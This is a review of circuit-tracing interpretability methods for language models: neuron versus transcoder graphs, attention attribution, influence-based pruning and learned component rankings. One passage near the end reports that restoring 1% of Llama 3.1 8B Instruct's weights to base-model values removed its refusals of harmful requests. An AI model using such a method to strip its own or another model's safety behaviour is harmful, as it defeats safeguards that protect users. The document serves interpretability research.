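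Removing 92.2% of the neurons still leaves 320 in each layer for each token, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). The CLT for Haiku averages 235 active features per token across all its layers. These are different models, and the CLT's shorter list comes with reconstruction errors. Even so, a neuron graph starts with many more candidates, and the ranking by influence has more to remove.

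The problem seems to grow with the size of the model. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share of neurons needed fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a November 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. A neuron always writes in the same direction, multiplied by its activation, so researchers can check which words that direction promotes. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct activates for a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and for the writer of the fourth Gospel (John the evangelist),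 and it promotes "John" in both cases. An automatic description of the neuron, written from the text that activates it, doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron might still contribute one concept on one prompt and an unrelated one on another, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning. But the result for single cases is the useful one for circuit tracing, because a node stands for what a neuron did on one prompt. The node's label still has to fit that prompt, and a general description of the neuron may not. A fact can also involve many nodes. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons were generally related to the fact.

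Researchers test circuit-tracing graphs by changing activations, so a unit should also be useful for steering the model's behaviour. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

Superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model, such as in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream has much more need to compress its contents than the MLPs do, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

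### Why transcoders won in 2025

Ameisen and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 when they compared the same kinds of unit. Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer transcoders on every measure, and both did much better than neurons. The measures included reconstruction error, the number of active units, and two interpretability scores assigned by a language model.

The two sides mostly measured different things. The 2025 scores depended on whether a unit made sense from the text that activates it. Arora and colleagues counted how many units it takes to control an output, which is possible without understanding any of them. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron writes. The "John" neuron would probably do badly on the 2025 test, because the text that activates it mixes password crackers and Gospels, but it does well on Shone and Dunlap's.

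The 2025 comparison with CLT features also put neurons at a disadvantage. Ameisen and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and set every activation below the threshold to zero, but a weakly active neuron can still have a large effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison should have kept all the neurons and ranked them with the same gradient-based tracing as the CLT features. A plain threshold would be especially damaging in a gated MLP, because it removes all the negative activations. Tigges and colleagues found that the neurons in their model had most of their influence at the negative and positive extremes of activation.

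The models also differed. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may have made neurons sparser, and mixture-of-experts models enforce sparsity by design. A poor result for neurons in an older or differently built model may therefore be weak evidence about neurons in current models.

In the fairest comparison so far, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured replacement scores on 30 prompts, using the same number of active units for neurons and transcoders. Between 10 and 100 active units, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but a second family, TopK transcoders, did not. Keeping every neuron gives a score of 1, because no error is left. At sizes people can read, a good transcoder still seems to give a more complete graph than neurons do, while a weaker one may not be worth training. The replacement score doesn't measure which graph is easier to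 understand. Testing that would require giving the same readers both graphs of the same prompt and comparing how well they predict the model's behaviour from each.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Switching from transcoder features to neurons changes only how the graph describes the MLPs. Like the transcoder method, RelP freezes the attention patterns, so neither graph shows why a head copied from one position rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues found that this gap made their graphs essentially useless on many prompts.

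Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the first mention of the name to the "Sally" output. In effect, it shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt, but not that the model picked this word because it had followed "Aunt" earlier. Researchers already understood this kind of copying in much smaller models, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could count as a step backwards here.

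Their second example was a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but it doesn't show the interesting part, which is how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Through further investigation that the graph had not prompted, the researchers found three features that were active on correct options and had a crucial effect on the answer.

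The usual interventions don't expose the gap either. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed a feature to test a graph, they kept the attention patterns from the original run, so the test also left out any effect the feature had on attention.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Anthropic's first remedy came in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split each head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The score depends on two vectors, one at the query position, where the head delivers information, and one at the key position, which it copies from:

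score = x_qᵀ W x_k

The matrix W belongs to the head. If x_q is a sum of features with activations aᵢ and directions vᵢ, and x_k is a sum of features with activations bⱼ and directions uⱼ, the score splits into

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W uⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Each term of the double sum belongs to one query feature and one key feature, and it is zero if either is inactive, which is why the method attributes attention to pairs of features. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs to rank for a single head and one pair of positions. These pairs aren't extra nodes in the graph, but someone who wants to know why an edge exists has to read the top-ranked ones.

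The researchers also need to know which attention heads carried an edge. In a transcoder graph, one edge can combine many routes through successive heads, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by replacing transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each route then passes through at most one head, so each head's contribution is easy to compute.

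This choice loses much of the benefit of a CLT. A concept that persists through several layers needs a node in each, as the Copenhagen features did in the per-layer graph. Effects through the MLPs are also no longer linear, so an edge may describe only how the model behaves very close to the original activations. Kamath and colleagues accepted these drawbacks because the two alternatives they tried, replacing attention layers and decomposing their outputs, built up larger errors.

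In return, the researchers could explain much more of the "Aunt Sally" prompt. One set of heads first copies "Aunt" information onto "Sally", mainly because "first name" features at the query position interact with "title preceding name" features at the key position. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features only where they affected the relevant heads' attention scores, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated when the first ones stopped attending.

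For the multiple-choice question, some heads generally tended to attend to "correct answer" features, and this tendency became stronger when the context called for choosing an option. Moving the features to the wrong options confirmed this. How the "correct answer" features arose remained partly unexplained, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

Knowing which attention heads carry an edge can matter as much as knowing the features. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. The features on "banana" that fed the two answers didn't explain the difference, but Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads responded when the colour fitted the fruit and another when it didn't. A graph that adds all heads together would not show which set was active.

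The method explains a head's scores but only part of its attention pattern, because the attention a head gives one position also depends on its scores for all the others. Finding out why a head did not attend to a position still takes manual inspection. The labels for heads also apply only to the prompt being studied, since Kamath and colleagues expect a head to do other things elsewhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a tool for examining what a head does across many texts.

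*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits an attention head's query and key vectors into a few interpretable components instead of pairing up every active feature. These components account for part of each attention score, and the method measures how much they leave unexplained.

### Replacing attention with features

Another remedy gives attention its own nodes. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University builds what it calls complete replacement models, which use transcoders for the MLPs and a module called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) for the attention layers. Lorsa has very many narrow heads, only a few of which are active at once. Each head carries information along a single direction, so it can serve as a feature in the graph.

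In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could draw these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Attention nodes appear as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Selecting a triangle shows the query and key features, singly and in pairs, that contributed most to its attention (Neuronpedia, *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*).

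The reader has many more nodes to sort. Neuronpedia labels the Lorsa features "16k-k64", which usually means about 16,000 features per layer with 64 active on each token. A 20-token prompt would then have up to 1,280 attention nodes per layer before pruning, compared with about 1,760 feature nodes in the whole CLT graph for 18L. Each triangle also has its own list of pairs.

Query-key transcoders produce fewer feature pairs. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026, on LessWrong) replaces all the attention layers and MLPs of GPT-2 with separate transcoders for queries, keys, the information that heads copy, and the MLPs. The query and key transcoders learn to reproduce the attention patterns of all the heads in a layer from one shared set of features. About 10–20 query features and as many key features are active on each token, which adds 20–40 features per token in each layer, plus those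 for the copied information. Two positions therefore have at most about 400 query-key feature pairs between them, compared with 10,000 in the example above.

Researchers can also retrain the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 whose heads attend to far fewer positions. This version needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attention-related attribution in a graph. In one example, five heads did what had taken more than forty. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but it explains the retrained model, and the original may have reached the same answer differently.

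## How features are ranked and pruned by their computed effect

A graph has far too many nodes for a person to read, whatever units they represent, so a program has to rank them by their effect on the answer. A feature's direct edge to the output is a poor measure of that effect, because many important features act through others. In the Dallas graph, for example, the "Dallas" features matter largely because they activate the "Texas" features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank nodes by influence, which counts every path from a node to the output.

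### Computing influence

The program starts from a matrix of edge weights, with one row for each target node and one column for each source. It replaces every weight with its absolute value and divides each row by its sum, so the inputs to each node add up to 1. Each entry of the resulting matrix, A, is the share of a target's input that comes from one source.

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Multiplying A by itself gives the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. Adding these up gives the influence matrix B:

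B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. The second form works because multiplying I − A by I + A + A² + … cancels every term except I. It lets the program invert one matrix instead of following each of the graph's paths, which can be enormous in number. A node's influence is its entry in the output node's row of B. If there are several output nodes, the program averages their rows, giving more weight to more probable tokens.

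In an invented example, a graph has one token, two features (F1 and F2), one error node and one output. The output receives 6 from F2, 3 from F1 and 1 from the error node. F2 receives 4 from F1 and 1 from the token, and F1 receives input only from the token. After normalisation, the output's inputs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, F2's are 0.8 and 0.2, and F1's single input is 1.

| Node | One step to output | Two steps | Three steps | Influence |
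|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.60 | none | none | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | none | 0.78 |
| Error | 0.10 | none | none | 0.10 |
| Token | none | 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42 | 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.48 | 0.90 |

F1 outranks F2, even though its direct edge is half as large as F2's, because F2 gets most of its input from F1. The four values add up to more than 1 because a path counts towards every node it passes through. Every path begins at either the token or the error node, so those two values add up to 1. The token's value of 0.90 is also the graph's replacement score.

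Suppose instead that the edge from F1 to the output is −3 rather than 3. F1 then lowers the answer's logit directly while raising it through F2. The absolute values haven't changed, so all the influences stay the same and F1 still outranks F2. But removing F1 would now lower the logit by only 1.8, because F2 would lose four fifths of its input, which would lower the logit by 4.8, and the loss of F1's direct effect would raise it by 3. Removing F2 would lower the logit by 6. Ranking the two features by the effect of removing them would therefore put F2 first.

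Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero before normalising. In this example, that would put F2 ahead, at 0.86 against 0.69. However, a feature that only suppresses others would then have a computed influence of zero, and suppression can be an important part of an explanation. Ignoring the sign is reasonable when deciding what to keep in a graph, as long as nobody takes a high rank as evidence that a feature helped produce the answer.

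Ameisen and colleagues tested whether influence predicts effects in the original model by removing every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Influence predicted the change better than the direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did. They also compared the influence of one feature on another with the measured effect of removing the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. This figure probably overstates the agreement somewhat, because their tests hold attention patterns fixed, which makes the direct part of each effect almost certain to match the graph.

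### Choosing where to cut

To prune the graph, the program sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the fewest whose influence adds up to at least a chosen share of the total, 80% by default. In the example above, the token and F1 account for 71% of the total of 2.38, and adding F2 brings the share to 96%, so the program keeps those three and removes the error node. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying the edge's share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score. These settings typically cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

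Ameisen and colleagues published four versions of the graph for one acronym prompt, each with a different node threshold. Input from removed nodes counts as input from errors in the completeness scores.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 4 points. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes and reduces completeness by 12 points. Each cut loses more completeness than the last, but the figures give no specific reason to stop at 0.8. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them manually to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to interpret. About a year later, Hanna and Ameisen used the same 80% and 98% thresholds on a different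 family of models.

The ranking is therefore automatic, but a person chose the threshold for how much of it to show. Other researchers worked on both the threshold and the ranking in 2026.

### Edges that survive many settings

The choice of threshold would matter less if researchers knew which parts of a graph survive under many different thresholds. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, proposed a way to find out. The program computes one attribution graph and prunes it several times, using a different pair of node and edge thresholds each time. Every edge e then gets a stability score:

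s(e) = number of settings in which e survives / total number of settings

Edges with a score of 1 form the core circuit. Other edges that survive in at least half of the settings count as possible alternative pathways, and the program flags the rest as noise.

The vote adds nothing if each looser setting keeps everything that the stricter ones keep, because the edges that survive every setting are then just those of the strictest one. This happened on all 50 prompts when Parekh tried three nested settings on Gemma 2 2B. The solution was to pair a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold in some settings and do the reverse in others. For example, keeping 60% of the node influence and 99% of the edge influence gives few nodes and many edges, while keeping 90% and 95% gives many nodes and few edges.

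Parekh tested nine pruning settings on Gemma and on 20 prompts for Llama 3.2 1B, using short factual completions about topics such as capitals, arithmetic and trivia. The edges kept by two settings had an average overlap of 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama, where 1 means identical. Parekh chose the settings to be different, so two researchers with similar habits would probably agree more. Still, the result shows how much a circuit can depend on a choice that researchers rarely discuss when they publish diagrams. The extra pruning adds only 0.19 seconds, or 5.5%, to the time needed to compute the graph.

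The best evidence that stable edges matter is an intervention on 20 prompts. Parekh replaced the activations of the core circuit's nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the logits moved towards that answer. The shift was 19.4 for the core nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes kept under at least one setting. It was only 1.6 for an equal number of nodes with similar influence. Stability therefore seems to provide some information that influence does not, although 20 prompts is a small sample.

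The claims about size are less convincing. Parekh reports that the core circuit is about 40 times smaller than the set of edges kept by at least one setting. This ratio is based on published counts of 625 and roughly 25,000 edges from a run with three nested settings, where the core is just the strictest setting's graph. With nine settings that weren't nested, the core retained about 81% of the graph's total influence in Gemma and 89% in Llama. But the same number of edges drawn at random from all the settings did at least as well on 13 of the 50 Gemma prompts, so this measure may not distinguish strong circuits from weak ones very well.

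The circuit from the best single setting for each prompt, chosen in hindsight, also beat the core circuit on 44 of the 50 Gemma prompts. CIRCUS is more useful for protecting against an unlucky threshold than for finding the ideal one. The researcher still has to choose a family of settings instead of a single setting, and Parekh acknowledges that a different family would give different scores.

### Choosing features before paying to describe them

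Pruning can save a reader's time, and it can also save money when a language model writes the labels, because each feature costs money to describe and check. Earlier pipelines often described all features or a random sample, including many unrelated to the behaviour being studied. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) first selects the features that matter to a task, then describes only those.

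PIE doesn't need a complete attribution graph. It compares a normal prompt with an altered one, such as a prompt with a different name in it, and scores each feature f at each token position t:

score(f, t) = Σₛ (Δa · wₛ) · gₛ

Here Δa is the difference in the feature's activation between the two prompts, wₛ is the vector that the feature writes at layer s per unit of activation, and gₛ is the gradient of the outcome measure at that layer. The score is ordinary attribution, summed over all the layers that a CLT feature writes to. For each prompt, the program keeps the K feature occurrences with the largest absolute scores.

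A feature can have a low score on its own and still matter in combination with another. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second step for features close to the cut-off. The program takes each of these borderline features, b, and pairs it with eight features, c, that are already safely in the selection. It then measures how much of the original behaviour M each pair restores beyond what the two features restore separately:

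synergy(b, c) = M(b and c) − M(b) − M(c)

The borderline feature moves up the ranking if the median synergy is positive. A negative median doesn't change the ranking, so a feature doesn't move down for duplicating another one.

In Llama 3.2 1B, this kept a feature that responds to words beginning with "J", which had fallen just short of the cut-off but had positive synergy (about 0.16) with a later feature for given names. Chen and colleagues think the spelling increases the model's confidence that a word like "Jacob" is a name. The "J" feature had negative synergy (about −0.38) with a feature specific to "Jacob", which suggests that the two carry much the same information.

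Chen and colleagues tested PIE on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B with publicly available CLTs. They used two tasks: completing Python documentation, and picking the right name to end a sentence, which Wang and colleagues had used to study GPT-2 small. They ran the replacement model with only the selected features and measured how far its predictions diverged from the original model's. With 100 features selected by PIE, the predictions matched the original's as closely as with roughly 4,000 features chosen at random from those active on the prompt.

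The second step helped most when the selection was small. With 50 features on the name task, it reduced the divergence from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma. Without it, PIE needed 75 features to do as well. Chen and colleagues conclude that the step cuts the work of describing and evaluating features by a third. That figure is approximate, because K counts feature occurrences on a single prompt, while the work depends on how many different features appear across the whole dataset. The figure also leaves out the computation needed to test the pairs. With 400 features or more, the step made almost no difference, and Chen and colleagues recommend skipping it.

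Random selection is a weak baseline, however, and the selected features left much of the models' behaviour unexplained. With 50 features on the name task, the circuit recovered only 30% of the preference for the right name in Llama and 34% in Gemma, so a reader may understand every one of those features and still miss most of the explanation. Even with 200 features, it recovered only 43% and 55%.

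Adding features has its own drawback, because the lower-ranked ones seem harder to describe. Chen and colleagues had a language model write each description and checked whether a second model could use it to write text that activated the feature. The average score for Llama on the documentation task fell from 0.77 to 0.64 when the selection grew from 50 features per prompt to 100.

Chen and colleagues also tried ranking features more directly, by replacing one at a time and observing the effect. This worked about as well as PIE with 50 features but hardly improved with more. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect when replaced individually. They attribute this to redundancy, meaning that when one feature changes, others make up for it. Beyond the first couple of hundred features, the ranking was no better than random.

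### Components that cover for each other

Redundancy can also put a ranking in the wrong order. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, explain the problem with a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. If we judged Suzy's throw only by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, we would conclude that it had no effect.

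In the name task, GPT-2 small similarly has a group of attention heads, called name movers, that copies the right name to the answer, and a group of backup heads that takes over if a researcher disables the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each group separately, giving it the values it takes on a contrasting prompt. The backups appeared much more important, with an effect of 0.74 against 0.14 for the name movers. When the researchers patched each group while holding later components at their original values, so that these couldn't compensate, the order reversed, with an effect of 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

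The components held in place are called witnesses. In this case, earlier research had already identified the backups, but usually nobody knows which components to hold. One could average over every combination of components to patch and components to hold, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' program, JuntaLearner, learns which combinations of heads are worth patching. Each head has a score that starts at zero. At every step, the program adds random noise to the scores and patches the k heads with the highest totals, optionally holding some later heads in place. It then uses the gradient to raise the scores of heads that make the patched set more damaging to the model's answer.

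The value of k starts large and shrinks, for Llama from 142 heads to 71, 43, 21 and finally 7. Large sets can include both a head and its backup, so they reveal effects that patching either one alone would miss. Smaller sets then help separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be in the same set. The final ranking comes from the gradients recorded during training, with a limit on how much any single step can contribute.

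The researchers tested this on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The five tasks were picking the right name, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, continuing a repeated sequence of words, and keeping track of which object is in which box. They used three measures:

- The removal effect is how much the preference for the right answer falls when the circuit is patched, compared with patching every head.
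- Faithfulness is how much of the preference remains when everything outside the circuit is patched.
- Task specificity is the removal effect minus the average damage to the model's other tasks.

Each score in the table is an average over the 15 combinations of model and task, and over a range of circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits.

| Method | Removal effect | Faithfulness | Task specificity |
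|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner performs about as well as the simple method of patching heads individually, despite the distortion in the GPT-2 example. Tuning it for each task gives it a clearer lead in task specificity. But those figures come from the best of dozens of configurations per task, and trying that many might be impractical for someone studying a new behaviour.

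Witnesses also helped less than expected from the GPT-2 example. Holding all the eligible heads in place worsened all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it improved task specificity but lowered the other two scores. Starting with large sets and shrinking them improved every measure on every model compared with training on one head at a time.

The stronger argument for JuntaLearner is its speed on large models. Patching heads individually takes one run per head for every pair of prompts, while the compute JuntaLearner needs doesn't depend on the number of candidates. On the slowest Llama task, JuntaLearner took 14–16 minutes and individual patching took 97. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than individual patching. Its ability to handle more candidates without more compute would be a bigger advantage for transcoder features, which are far more numerous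 than heads, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues have not tested it on them.

### Learning a ranking for every circuit size

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) also learn a ranking by gradient descent, but they patch everything outside the circuit and try to preserve the model's answer, instead of patching the circuit and looking for the greatest damage.

Every component i, such as a head, a neuron or a feature, has a score sᵢ. At each training step, the program draws a random budget k, anywhere from one component to nearly all of them, and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1:

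αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + cₖ), with cₖ chosen so that the weights add up to k

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The program then runs the model with each component's output replaced by αᵢ times its own output plus (1 − αᵢ) times its output on a contrasting prompt. The gradient shows how to change the scores to better preserve the model's original answer. For example, with a budget of 50, about 50 components' worth of the original computation remains, and the components that most help preserve the answer gain in score.

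Since the budget keeps changing, the same scores have to produce a good circuit at every size. Raising the budget raises every weight, so small circuits sit inside larger ones like Russian dolls, which gives the method its name. Older methods of this kind had to train separately for each circuit size, which Arora and colleagues estimate takes about 50 times as much compute.

With the simplest form of gradient descent, the first training step of Matryoshka attribution gives, on average, a weighted version of integrated gradients, the kind of multi-point attribution that Marks and colleagues used. Later steps measure each component while others are partly replaced, so the scores can reflect interactions between components. Training used 500 examples to rank attention heads and whole MLPs, and 5,000 to rank neurons or sparse autoencoder features, with one backward pass per example.

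When it was published, the method ranked first on the leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of models and tasks. Its average score for circuits made of edges was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes and averages the results. A circuit that matched the original model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favored the right answer much more strongly than the full model did, probably because they left out components that make that answer less likely.

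Arora and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They add that the benchmark gives most of its weight to large circuits, so even a random ranking scores about 0.25. They also introduce a second measure, compactness, which is based on how often a circuit still favors the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. On that measure, Matryoshka attribution was either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on component type. It is clearly a strong method, but it is not three times as useful as the runner-up for understanding a model.

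Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two learned rankings on circuits made of heads and MLPs. When they counted overshooting the original model as an error, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of a possible 12 on the benchmark, and Matryoshka attribution scored 1.0. On their own 15 combinations, Matryoshka attribution had better faithfulness in eight, while JuntaLearner had a larger removal effect in 12 and better task specificity in 13. These results come from the developers of one of the two methods, but they fit how each was trained. Components that can produce an answer by themselves may not be necessary, since the model may have backups elsewhere. A researcher therefore has to decide whether to look for sufficient or necessary components before choosing a ranking.

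Neither method can directly replace influence, because both learn one ranking for a whole task from many pairs of prompts, while an attribution graph explains a single prompt. Arora and colleagues suggest that a future version could train a network to predict scores for individual examples. They tested their method on features from sparse autoencoders in Llama 3.1 8B, where it had a higher benchmark score than the alternatives, but not on transcoder features.

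### A ranking without an explanation

In a different experiment, Arora and colleagues ranked the changes that fine-tuning had made to a model's weights. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuses harmful requests, while the base model it was fine-tuned from does not. The program learned which weights to restore to their values in the base model, using a reward for answers that complied with harmful requests. Restoring 1% of the weights removed the refusals, while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell slightly, from 81.0% to 79.5%.

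The experiment located a behaviour precisely, but the list of weights doesn't explain how the model recognises a harmful request or what makes it refuse. Rankings of features have the same limitation. A feature might rank third by influence on the Dallas prompt, but its rank wouldn't show that it represents Texas, or that the features ranked fifth and ninth do the same job. A highly ranked feature isn't necessarily a good target for an intervention either, and top-ranked features have done poorly in attempts to swap one entity for another. Programs can now select features by their effect with little human help, but a person or another program still has to work out what those features do.

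## What a person still chooses, and why

Anthropic's researchers made several decisions by hand in their 2025 papers. They picked a prompt and the output token to explain, worked out what each feature meant, grouped features into supernodes, left out nodes they found uninteresting, and sometimes added features that were inactive on the prompt. They also made choices when testing the result, such as how strongly to change a feature.

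### The prompt and the token

An attribution graph explains a single output token, so when the answer is longer, someone has to guess which token involves the interesting decision. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to find out why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. They traced the token "I" because the model usually begins a refusal with "I apologize".

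Sometimes a researcher has to trace more than one token. Given a first line of verse ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit", they found that "rabbit" features were already active on the line break before the second line, though they had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end. They then traced "like", a word in the middle of the line, and found that the same features had influenced it. The graph for "rabbit" alone would not have shown that the planned rhyme affected the words leading up to it.

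Researchers also adapt the prompt to the model. The small model 18L adds much better when a sum begins with "calc:", so Ameisen and colleagues included the prefix. They kept it for Haiku to make the comparison fair. Lindsey and colleagues studied whether Haiku's written reasoning matched its internal computation, using prompts where they already had a clear guess about the result. They acknowledge that this is easier than auditing a model without knowing what to look for.

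### What each feature means

The easiest features to label are in the early layers, where many respond to particular tokens, and in the late layers, where many promote particular tokens. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract. For these, Ameisen and colleagues also looked at the features each one connects to. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* adds that people often work backwards from the output and consider a feature's layer and position in the prompt.

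The right label for a feature can depend on the prompt. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph activates on text about the state's law and government, but law and government have little to do with why the model answered "Austin". In a graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues put a feature in the Michael Jordan group even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Someone describing that feature without seeing the prompt would probably mention synergy first.

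Ameisen and colleagues found that even imperfect labels revealed a lot of structure, but they say their labels were usually much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature activates.

Addition gave the researchers a rare chance to check their feature labels, because there are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100. They ran them all to see which ones activated each feature, and found they had made numerous mistakes when labelling the features from ordinary text. For example, they had thought one feature represented a sum ending in 5, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

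One of the texts that activate the feature cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, from 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year. A reader sees that the feature is active just before a number ending in 5, but would need to know when the journal was founded to see that the 5 comes from adding the final digits of 36 and 1959.

The mistake matters because the two labels describe different steps in the calculation. A feature that reads directly from the two numbers has a preactivation f that is the sum of a contribution from each, so

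f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose a feature's input is one contribution from the first number plus one from the second. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both totals contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both of those inputs are above its threshold, so at least one of the other two must be too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. So no single feature can go straight from the two numbers to "the sum is 5", and there has to be a step in between with features for particular combinations, such as 6 and 9. Labelling the feature for 6 and 9 "the sum ends in 5" leaves that step out of the explanation.

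The researchers also confused features that represent approximate sums at different levels of precision. For most behaviours, nobody can catch such errors by running every possible prompt. Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be much worse for a behaviour like refusal, which may involve dozens of slightly different features.

### Which features belong together

When 18L completes an acronym prompt with "DAG", three features are active on "Digital". Each responds to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore merged them into one supernode. On a prompt about capitalisation, the same features might belong in separate groups.

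The researchers grouped features that activate on similar text, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, choosing the criterion according to what they wanted to show. They generally wanted the members of a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction.

Features with similar meanings can fail the second requirement. In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues found a late feature that activates when "Austin" is likely to come next but makes the model less likely to say it. Someone who looked only at the text that activates this feature might group it with the "say Austin" features, which have the opposite effect. The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but aren't sure.

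How broad a group should be depends on the question. In one example, the prompt described a pregnant patient with symptoms of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, but didn't name the condition. Lindsey and colleagues grouped features for the word "preeclampsia", for some of its symptoms and for general discussion of the condition together. They wanted to know whether the model had represented the diagnosis internally before suggesting a follow-up question, and all of these features were evidence that it had. Someone studying how the model distinguishes the disease from its symptoms would need to group these features separately.

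People group features into fairly small supernodes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports an average of 6.6 supernodes per graph, with about five features in each, across 15 graphs that people annotated for the *circuit-tracer* library.

### Why single features are not enough

Supernodes are needed because not every feature matches one step in the computation. One reason is feature splitting, in which a dictionary contains many narrow features instead of the one general feature needed for the explanation. Because of this splitting, no feature was active on all twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during".

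Splitting can also leave gaps in the general features, which is known as feature absorption. For example, a feature for US cities may stay inactive for New York and Los Angeles because those cities have features of their own. A smaller dictionary may split features less, but it also captures less of the computation.

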